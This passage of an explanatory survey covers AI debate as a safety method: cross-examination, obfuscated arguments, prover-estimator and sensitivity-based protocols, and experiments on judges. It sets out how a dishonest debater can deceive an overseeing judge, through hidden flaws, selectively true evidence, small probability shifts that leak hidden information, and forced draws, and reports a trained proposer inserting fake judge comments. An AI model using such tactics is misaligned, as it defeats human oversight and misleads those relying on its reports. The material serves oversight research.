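Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Their method uses a single prover, which lists every question it would put to a person, with the answers, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the list. The prover then gives a short cryptographic proof that carrying out the task with those answers leads to the claimed result. The judge picks a few entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks real people the same questions.

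Random checks work if the result would stay the same when a small share of the answers were wrong, because a dishonest prover then has to falsify more than that share to change the result. If 1% of the answers are false, 300 random checks will miss all of them only about 5% of the time. But if one false answer in a million is enough to change the result, random checks will almost certainly miss it. The judge then needs an opponent to point to it, as with the one rejected document among a million in the previous section.

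Chen and colleagues argue that tasks relying on human judgement should tolerate a few wrong answers, since people make mistakes. This is reasonable for a review of hundreds of studies, but less so for a contract, where one bad clause can matter more than all the others.

### What a hash leaves open

A hash proves which words Alice wrote but not what she meant by them. If the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate had published a hash of its argument before the first round, the phrase "its displacement increases" in the record would still have both meanings. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because every entry is a number or a machine instruction with an exact definition.

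The caffeine review falls in between. Suppose Alice excludes a study because "the groups were not comparable". Bob shows that the two groups had the same average age. Alice replies that she meant they differed in how much coffee they drank before the trial. A Merkle proof would confirm that her record is intact, but a copy of Alice saved when she wrote the line could have told Bob which difference she meant before he chose his objection.

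A hash has the advantage of binding anyone, including a person or a company using its own computers. Questioning a copy works only if the copy is genuine. If Alice's owner runs the copy, the owner could use a different model or add later messages to the context. Combining the two methods could prevent this. The commitments that Yao and colleagues use already cover a model's weights, input and output. If Alice's owner published such a commitment to her weights and context when she made a claim, a challenger could later check that the copy's answer came from the same model with nothing added to the context. A laboratory that trains both debaters on its own machines doesn't need the hash, because it controls each copy's input.

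## False arguments that survive consistent answers

Barnes's team designed cross-examination to catch debaters who contradict their earlier claims. By December 2020 they had found that a dishonest debater could stand by every claim and still argue for a false conclusion. The debater builds a long argument from precise claims, with a false step that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and wrote that they had no fix for it.

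Consistent answers are supposed to show the honest debater which step to attack, but here it doesn't know which step is false.

### Denying that a number has factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Suppose two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

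The honest debater says that it does. It cites the result of a primality test and gives a two-step proof that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. It picks a number *X* and offers two steps of its own:

1. No prime smaller than *X* divides RSA-2048.
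2. No prime between *X* and RSA-2048 divides it either.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none in the rest of the range. At least one of these claims is false, and the debater chooses *X* so that each looks equally likely to be the false one. Both claims are unambiguous, and a saved copy of the debater will answer "no" every time it is asked whether there is a factor below *X*. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range in two. After about two thousand halvings, a range contains a single number that the judge can test by division, but the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge each time, because choosing correctly every time would let it factor RSA-2048.

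The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that it knows one of the two steps must be wrong but can't tell which. If the judge spot-checks both arguments, every step of the honest one is correct, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none. But they found other cases where the two kinds of argument are harder to tell apart.

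### One false claim in 1,024

A dishonest debater can use formal logic to hide a flaw in an argument of any size. The notation *P* ⇒ *Q* means "if *P*, then *Q*", which logicians count as false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks an unrelated statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*, which together imply *F*. Because *F* is false, *A* ⇒ *F* is false if *A* is true, and otherwise *A* itself is false.

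The debater can defend any claim *Z* in a similar way, by picking another uncertain statement *P* and claiming both

*P* ⇒ *Z* and (*P* ⇒ *Z*) ⇒ *Z*.

If *Z* is true, both of these are true. If *Z* is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if *P* is true, the second if *P* is false. Each time the debater breaks its claims down, the number of claims doubles, but only one of them is false. With *B* as the uncertain statement in the defence of *A*, and *C* in the defence of *A* ⇒ *F*, two levels give four claims:

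| Uncertain statements | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| *A* false, *B* true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* false, *B* false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* true, *C* true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* true, *C* false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

After *d* levels there are 2^*d* claims, one of which is false, so at depth 10 the false claim is one of 1,024. An honest debater who doesn't know the truth of the uncertain statements can only challenge claims at random, and would need about 2,400 debates for a 90% chance of challenging the false one.

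The honest debater can state how unsure it is, and the rules that Barnes and Christiano had developed allow for this. Picking the better answer each time would reward overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% looks better than one who says 98%. The team therefore scored probabilities with a rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the accurate probability scores best on average. Debaters also answer each question assuming that their opponent's earlier claims are true. The honest debater can then give *A* a probability of 50%, and *A* ⇒ *F* a probability of zero if *A* is true, which puts on record that the argument fails. But the judge can still confirm this only by finding the false claim.

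A debater can also follow a looser version of the recipe in ordinary language. It picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, makes sure the sub-claim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and repeats. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In their examples, including the iceberg and a ball on a string, they saw no easier way to find the flaw than to examine every claim.

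The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The debaters' largest disagreement over any claim at the bottom of an argument was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

### What debaters with limited time can establish

In the proof that cross-examination reaches NEXP, Bob names the one bad clause among perhaps 2^100. A debater limited to polynomial time can't find that clause, even if it knows that one exists. With such debaters, the judge can trust an argument only if a polynomial-time search would have exposed a flaw. The argument must therefore be either short enough to check completely or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are false.

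Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough computing power to go through every step of an argument, the debaters could write the whole argument out and let a model trained to imitate a human check it. This corresponds to the complexity class MA, the problems where a "yes" answer has a polynomial-length proof that a polynomial-time judge can check using random numbers. (The letters stand for Merlin, who writes the proof, and Arthur, who checks it.) MA lies inside PSPACE, so realistic debaters lose the gain from cross-examination, and probably also much of what plain debate could reach in theory. Cross-examination is still useful for clearing up ambiguity, which can occur in short arguments too.

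One reader of the post asked why the debaters shouldn't start by writing detailed arguments, then read and quote each other's. The honest debater could quote an unsupported sentence and demand the support. A team member replied that this works, and is close to how they would expect to run debate in practice, but that it "doesn't get us beyond MA". The original hope was that two debaters could settle a question by examining a few points in an argument too large for anyone to write down. The written records in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoid obfuscated arguments by requiring an argument small enough to write down.

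The restriction excludes many things that experts know. A physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer because the problem resembles hundreds of others, yet be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check. Another reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument looks obfuscated. The reply was that the reasons for thinking so might be equally hard to defend, for example that setting up the problem this way "feels like it will make things messy".

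### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers the main reply to the problem. In earlier forms of recursive debate, the opponent has to know which sub-claim to attack. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the debater making the argument has to show that these estimates are wrong.

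Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. After Bob has given a probability for Alice's original answer, each round goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim down into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and together.
4. The judge's side works out what these estimates imply for the current claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
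5. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the next claim.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. A non-communicating copy of Alice, which has seen none of the debate, supplies the details that the last claim depends on, so her answers in that round have to be consistent with each other.

In the formal-logic example, Bob can consistently give *F* a probability of zero, give *A* and *A* ⇒ *F* 50% each, and say that *A* and *A* ⇒ *F* are never both true. To profit, Alice has to say which of the two deserves more than 50%, but like Bob, she doesn't know. When a flaw is hidden at random among many sub-claims, Bob can spread his doubt evenly over them, so he is only slightly wrong about whichever one Alice picks.

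Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's opening estimate, which gives her a reason to answer correctly. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late more than recovers her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always hold a dishonest Alice to a low reward, on average over many questions, without needing vastly more computing power than she has. But their bound on the computing power he needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round. It contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. They also prove only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof's procedure for constructing it requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the strategy another way.

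The proof also assumes that Bob knows whatever Alice knows, and cross-examination relies on the same assumption. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language account of the method, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two should be similar models and that Bob should have access to Alice's thoughts or context.

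### How much may depend on one step

The drawback of this protection is that an honest Alice can lose. If her argument fails as soon as one of its thousand steps is false, Bob can lie about the conclusion by being only slightly wrong about each step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors coincide. A low *ρ* means that no small group of sub-claims decides the outcome.

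| Alice's argument | False sub-claims needed to overturn it | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support the drug, and 66 of them do | 17 | about 4 |
| Most of 99 studies support the drug, and 50 of them do | 1 | 50 |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 1,000 |

The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. This made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each sub-claim instead.

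Alice loses if her honest argument isn't stable, just as she would with a false one, because the protocol can't distinguish the two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety. They suggest using the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, while debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims with formal proofs that a computer checks. Brown-Cohen and Irving add that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but a judge who sees three pieces of evidence may not be able to tell whether they are independent.

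Barnes admired the technical work but said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. The problem in those examples was how to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both. Barnes noted that requiring stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed with Barnes that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes still had some hope, because such arguments might be rare in practice, or a future protocol might detect when the debaters could have found a flaw.

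### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her argument has a *ρ* above the agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with weights calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

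Bob can challenge a false argument without knowing which sub-claims are false. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of picking a misreported one. If she says that 50 of 99 support it, one misreported paper could reverse the result, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

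In general, Bob moves to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/*ρ* in each round, so he catches a lie after *d* rounds with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With 99 sub-claims per claim, five rounds and *ρ* at 4, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024. A few thousand debates would almost certainly expose the lie, while the full argument has 9.5 billion claims at its lowest level.

The method covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees, which hold for each question rather than only on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

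Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. Such a method must ask people on the order of *ρ*^*d* questions to find a false claim, even if an honest Bob and the judge work together and see the whole argument. In the earlier formal-logic construction, each step depends on two claims that must both be true, so *ρ* is 2, and ten levels require on the order of 2^10, or 1,024, questions. For that argument, Bob's calculated weights are no better than blind guessing. They conclude that further progress requires assuming something more about human judgement, or perhaps using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

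### A trial with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, to play prover-estimator debate. Each debate was over the claim that a particular answer was correct, using questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages often several thousand words long. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, were used in place of human judges and checked the final claims several times, taking a majority vote.

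Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each claim. After every iteration, the researchers trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Every fifth iteration they trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

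Neither player showed clear signs of learning. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its Brier score fluctuated widely, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. By one measure, training barely changed the prover from the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even when it could see the passage.

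Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way training works, not merely to scale, but their evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't play the game under any incentives, and they list model size, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. They also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the trial can't show whether the method resists obfuscation. It does show that a proof about ideal players doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will produce them.

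### True statements that mislead

A dishonest debater may not need to make a false claim. Suppose a drug worked in three of twelve trials. A debater arguing for the drug describes only those three, and does so accurately. Questioning saved copies of the debater would only confirm each description, and an opponent who must challenge one of the three claims will lose.

Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can make this question the topic of the next round and argue that the nine missing trials matter more than the three the opponent cited. The judge then considers what the claims support together, but this brings back some of the weighing of whole arguments that recursion was meant to avoid.

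The added question helps only when the misleading impression concerns the answer under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater who is right about that answer but uses the argument to influence what the judge believes about something else. In the paper's example, the debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The verdict is correct and each piece of evidence may be accurate, so the opponent has nothing to refute.

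The caffeine-review protocol measures how far this can go. In it, the probabilities Alice states determine how often "yes" appears in the record. She adds a small amount, Δ, to every probability if the hidden hypothesis is true and subtracts Δ if the hypothesis is false.

When the protocol's sensitivity limit *K* is 1, Bob objects if one of Alice's probabilities differs from his own estimate by 1/300 or more. Holland and colleagues' first theorem shows that shifts below 1/2,400 change Alice's chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. With a shift of about that size on an evenly balanced question, "yes" would appear in the record about 50.04% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 49.96% if it is false. One such entry reveals almost nothing, but the information grows in proportion to the square of the shift (Δ²) times the number of steps, until little about the hypothesis remains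 hidden, which takes several million steps at this size of shift.

A larger shift reveals the hypothesis sooner, since doubling Δ quadruples the information per step, but it also makes Bob more likely to object and win. Alice therefore has a range of shifts large enough to inform the judge and small enough to be safe, and this range is most useful to her in long debates. The calculation measures the information in the record, but a judge might not notice the pattern or draw the intended conclusion. It also applies only where human answers are uncertain, because Alice cannot shift the probability at a step with a definite answer.

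### Checking for drift

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a pattern across rounds as well as to a single estimate. The judge takes the last *W* rounds, measures how people answer each question, and averages the differences from Alice's estimates. Honest errors fall on both sides and tend to cancel, while a constant shift remains. The check can detect shifts √*W* times smaller than a comparable check on one round can. An honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose constant shift is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time.

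This requires much more work from the judge. To reach the shifts that were previously safe for Alice, the window has to cover more than 256 rounds. With a window of 400 and *K* at 1, the published constants require about 18 billion human answers, compared with about 20 million for an objection to one estimate. The constants are loose, but even a version that needed far fewer answers would multiply the number required by the length of the window.

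The check also detects only shifts in a constant direction. Alice could raise her probabilities in odd-numbered rounds and lower them in even-numbered ones when the hypothesis is true, and do the opposite when it is false. The differences would cancel in the average, but anyone who knew the pattern could learn just as much from the record. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee applies to the strategy they studied and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

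Limiting what the judge sees may be a less demanding remedy. Holland and colleagues' calculation assumes that the judge sees Alice's whole record, but a judge needs only her final line when nobody objects, or the disputed step when somebody does. They mention restricted access as a possible remedy but haven't analysed it. Even the disputed step alone can reveal the secret, because it shows the judge Alice's exact probability, and in their model its last digits can reveal which way she shifted it.

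## What makes a contradiction costly: judges, rewards and training

A debater can show the judge two conflicting answers from saved copies of its opponent, but the opponent is penalized only if the judge rules against it. Training won't discourage contradictions if judges overlook or excuse them. The critic that reversed its verdict in its closing turn still won, even though the judge could probably see the reversal.

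### Telling the judge that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues addressed this by telling the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied, that debater can't be the honest one and should lose, however good the rest of its case. The judge therefore looks for a single proven lie instead of weighing two whole arguments.

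The assumption will often be false, but Barnes and colleagues reply that only the best strategy matters. If an honest debater wins more than half its debates against every dishonest strategy, no dishonest strategy can be the best, no matter how the judge rules when both debaters lie.

A simple model, which is not the team's own, shows what this requires of a judge. Say that the judge correctly convicts the dishonest debater in a share *c* of debates, wrongly convicts the honest one in a share *f*, and picks at random in the rest. The honest debater then wins a share of

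*c* + (1 − *c* − *f*)/2 = 1/2 + (*c* − *f*)/2.

Honesty is the best strategy whenever *c* is larger than *f*, even if both are small. The team's target of 90% correct verdicts is much harder to reach because it requires *c* to exceed *f* by 0.8. Cross-examination should raise *c* by exposing contradictions, but it can also raise *f*, since a questioner who asks ten times will sometimes catch an honest debater in a slip.

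### When both debaters lie

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not find it, because training works through small changes. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge might reliably prefer complete honesty to dishonesty without preferring a little dishonesty to a lot. A debater would then gain nothing by cutting its lies from ten to nine, and training might never reach complete honesty.

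A commenter on the team's post replied that the more blatant liar will tend to lose, because its first catchable lie comes sooner. For example, if one debater tells a catchable lie in 30% of rounds and the other in 10%, and the debate runs until someone exposes a lie, the first debater loses 73% of the time and wins 19%. In the remaining 8%, both lie in the same round. If the first debater lies in only 20% of rounds, it loses 64% of the time and wins 29%, so it gains by lying less even though neither debater is honest.

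The commenter added that this depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about side issues, since a debater losing on one point will argue that the point is irrelevant. The reply also applies only to lies the opponent can catch. A debater can gain just as much by hiding its lies better as by telling fewer, and an obfuscated argument may contain no catchable lie.

Averaging several verdicts also helps training to reward small improvements. In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues divided the reward according to eight votes, so changing one vote shifted an eighth of the reward. But averaging also rewards a critic for a false charge that wins only one vote in eight. This may be why the critic kept quibbling over ambiguous wording, even though doing so seldom won it a majority.

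### Matching one's copies while surprising the opponent

Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium. If they are right, training could fail to settle down. A dishonest debater has to give answers that match those of its own copies while surprising its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

The team version of rock-paper-scissors shows the difficulty. In the ordinary game, choosing at random is a stable strategy, because no opponent can beat it on average. In the team game, teammates lose unless they match, so a team that always plays rock beats two random players in seven games out of nine and loses one. But a team that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to rock. Some single move is better than any random mixture whatever the other team does, but every single move loses to another,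 so there is no equilibrium.

Punishing contradictions within each debate doesn't stop such switches between debates. The iceberg debater could mean the ice alone until its opponent learns the reply, then switch to meaning the ice and the air, and no judge would see a contradiction.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles in their experiment by pairing each player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer kept improving against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, and the critic against a fixed proposer for about the first 25%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. This is encouraging for debate in general, but the experiment had no cross-examination, so the players had no incentive to match their copies while surprising their opponents.

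### Draws and concessions

A debater that expects to lose may try to prevent a clear result. Barnes and colleagues list delay, confusion and forced draws as possible dishonest strategies, and suspect that cross-examination could create new ones. For example, a dishonest debater might fill the transcript with trivial differences between answers from its opponent's copies.

If a draw counts as half a win, a debater that can always force one does as well as an honest debater, and the argument that honesty is the best strategy fails. The 2019 rules require the judge to choose a winner, but a thoroughly confused judge will choose more or less at random, so the problem remains. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs and found that debate then did no better than training without a critic. They also got poor results with critics that didn't learn during training. They conclude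 that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, which explains the poor results with fixed critics but not the result with draws.

The rules on winning also affect what a concession means. Under the 2019 instructions, if a debate ended because the debaters had ceded every objection, the judge had to assume that each of those objections would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this was wrong. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and its opponent raises an objection with a 20% chance of success. If the honest debater challenges the objection, that dispute decides the debate, and its chance of winning falls to 80%. If it would still have an 85% chance after ceding, it should cede, even though the objection is probably false. The opponent gains by raising the objection, because its own chance rises from 10% to 15%. Open withdrawal is part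 of being committed to a claim, but here the honest debater would be withdrawing something it still had good reason to believe.

### Judges that check and judges that repeat

A judge is unlikely to punish a contradiction if it doesn't check what the debaters say. In a May 2026 study of debate as a source of reward labels, Elasky and colleagues examined how often judges check, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when the judge heard only the proposer's defence.

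The team also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself, and the table shows the results.

| Proposer and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
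| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges checked the solution much less often once they had a critic to summarise. If an honest debater showed such a judge two conflicting quotations, the judge would probably report the accusation and the denial without comparing the quotations.

The other judges may also have relied heavily on the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the judge in the stronger Qwen pairing had a recall (a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because questions that mislead the critic are also harder for the judge, but the researchers suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's view without checking it. Relying on the critic raises *c* when the critic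 is accurate, but it raises *f* once the critic learns to lie.

An opponent can nevertheless keep a judge checking arguments carefully. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solution step by step, and its verdicts stayed correlated with the correct answers for much longer.

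A debater can be right and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic became accurate when they rewarded it for correctly labelling solutions itself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. A debater that has found a real contradiction would have similar trouble convincing the judge.

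### The value of a reply

A debater usually presents evidence from cross-examination after its opponent has made a case, so it matters whether judges use later turns. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals in the pairings where debate helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. However, the rules stopped debaters from switching positions during a debate, and the researchers had not trained them to win, so rebuttals had fewer changes of position to expose. The researchers limit the finding to labelling answers and say that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

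Arcadia Alignment imitated training with selection, which takes fewer resources. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 texts per question. It then favoured the texts that a weaker judge scored highest for their side, much as training reinforces behaviour that earns more reward. The group applied this "best-of-N" method to 28 questions from three sets of tasks.

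On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but made them less accurate. Adding a critique prevented the drop in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped with visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. Selection can only choose among outputs the model already produces, so it may miss strategies a debater would learn gradually over many questions.

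Arcadia Alignment also compared ordinary critiques with the most damaging of ten. Choosing the most damaging critique did not measurably change the solutions' accuracy, but the group calls this result inconclusive because the estimates were noisy. The 2019 rules allow similar cherry-picking among a saved copy's answers, and the experiment gives no evidence that this helps. However, the experiment's judge had to give its verdict in a single token, without reasoning first, which made it poorly suited to comparing two quotations.

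A reply seems to help most when the judge is weak. When Kenton and colleagues let the proposer answer the critic in some runs with a weakened judge, the proposer's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations, yet the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading them. The two weakest judges in the table also checked about twice as often in full debates as after the critic's opening alone, but their verdicts were no more accurate. Perhaps a reply reminds a weak judge that the critic's claim is in dispute, which the judge must recognise before it can punish a contradiction.

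### Human judges and weaker models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The researchers picked participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

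Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The five experiments included 507 people. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85% to 79%, which could also be due to chance.

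In the simple model above, 57.6% corresponds to a gap of about 0.15 between *c* and *f*, compared with the 0.8 needed for 90%. Over many debates, an honest debater would have a small advantage. It is also unclear from the result how the judges treated contradictions. Carro and colleagues instructed both debaters to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise come to argue the same position in different words. The debaters weren't being trained, so no reward or penalty enforced the instruction.

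Prior beliefs could also make a judge forgive contradictions by one side. The researchers told some AI judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Reading a debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when it had the true belief, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when it had the false one. A judge that takes a debate as support for what it already believes will probably excuse contradictions by the debater it agrees with. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% with the false belief, so the effect varies between models.

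One way to avoid punishing honest debaters would be to count only confident verdicts. In a larger group of people who had read a debate, 61.3% chose correctly. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% did. But ignoring everyone else would leave most debates without a result, and a debater who expects to lose would prefer no result to a verdict.

### Lying in support of the right verdict

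In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, not whether its reasoning was sound, so a proposer that contradicted itself but reached the correct answer was supposed to win. The team acknowledges that this makes judging harder, because a judge that finds a flaw in the reasoning may still have to work out the answer itself.

Applying the 2019 instruction to this format would cause a different problem. If the critic attacked a wrong solution with an invented quotation instead of pointing to the real error, the proposer could prove that the quotation was false, and the judge would rule against the critic for lying. Because one player's loss is the other's gain, the proposer would then earn the full reward for a wrong solution. The instruction assumes that at least one debater is honest, which isn't true in this case.

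A separate penalty would avoid this. Kenton and colleagues deduct reward from a critic that exceeds its word limit, without adding the deducted amount to the proposer's reward. A training run could do the same to a debater whose saved copies contradict each other, and leave the judge to decide only whether the answer is right. Debaters might then learn to answer vaguely, since vague answers rarely conflict.

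Software can prevent debaters from inventing quotations. Under the 2019 rules, debaters could refer to earlier text by number, and judges were told to trust that the number and the text matched. Debaters can still misdescribe what the text means. Kenton and colleagues suggest that different formats, or rules in the judge's prompt, might reduce the critic's tricks, but they have not tested this yet.

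As of December 2026, no published training run appears to have let debaters question saved copies of each other. The small prover-estimator trial by Guan and Hou can't substitute for one, because neither player clearly learned to play. Such copies can already be made. During training, Kenton and colleagues picked a turn at random, kept everything before it fixed, and generated several independent responses from that point. Inserting an opponent's question there would turn those responses into answers from saved copies. The run could track how specific the answers are and how often they conflict, to find out whether punishing contradictions makes debaters more consistent or only more vague.

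## Whether questioning exposes false claims in practice

Punishing contradictions discourages false claims only if they lead to more contradictions than true claims do. Nobody appears to have measured whether they do in debaters trained to win. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers question language models about facts, ask them the same question many times, or try to detect their lies, and from psychologists' interviews with pairs of liars.

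### An examiner and an examinee

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, used one language model to question another about a claim it had made. The examinee states the claim. The examiner questions the examinee and decides whether the claim is true, without consulting any outside source. The same model can play both roles under different instructions. There are three stages:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions, which the examinee answers.
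2. The examiner asks follow-up questions until it has no more or the exchange reaches five turns.
3. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. Any other reply counts as a rejection.

In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejected the claim.

The team took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, Natural Questions contains real users' queries, and LAMA and PopQA contain simple facts, with many of those in PopQA about obscure subjects. The table shows the results when ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) played both roles and the majority of three examinations decided the verdict. The last column shows the results when the team only asked ChatGPT whether it was sure.

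| Dataset | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | False claims caught by "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 76% | 3% | 25% |
| TriviaQA | 81% | 4% | 18% |
| Natural Questions | 76% | 12% | 29% |
| PopQA | 84% | 15% | 36% |

Telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure caught 52% to 67% of the false claims, but on LAMA and TriviaQA about half of the claims it flagged were true. Without follow-up questions, the share of false claims that GPT-3 caught as examiner fell by 6% to 10%.

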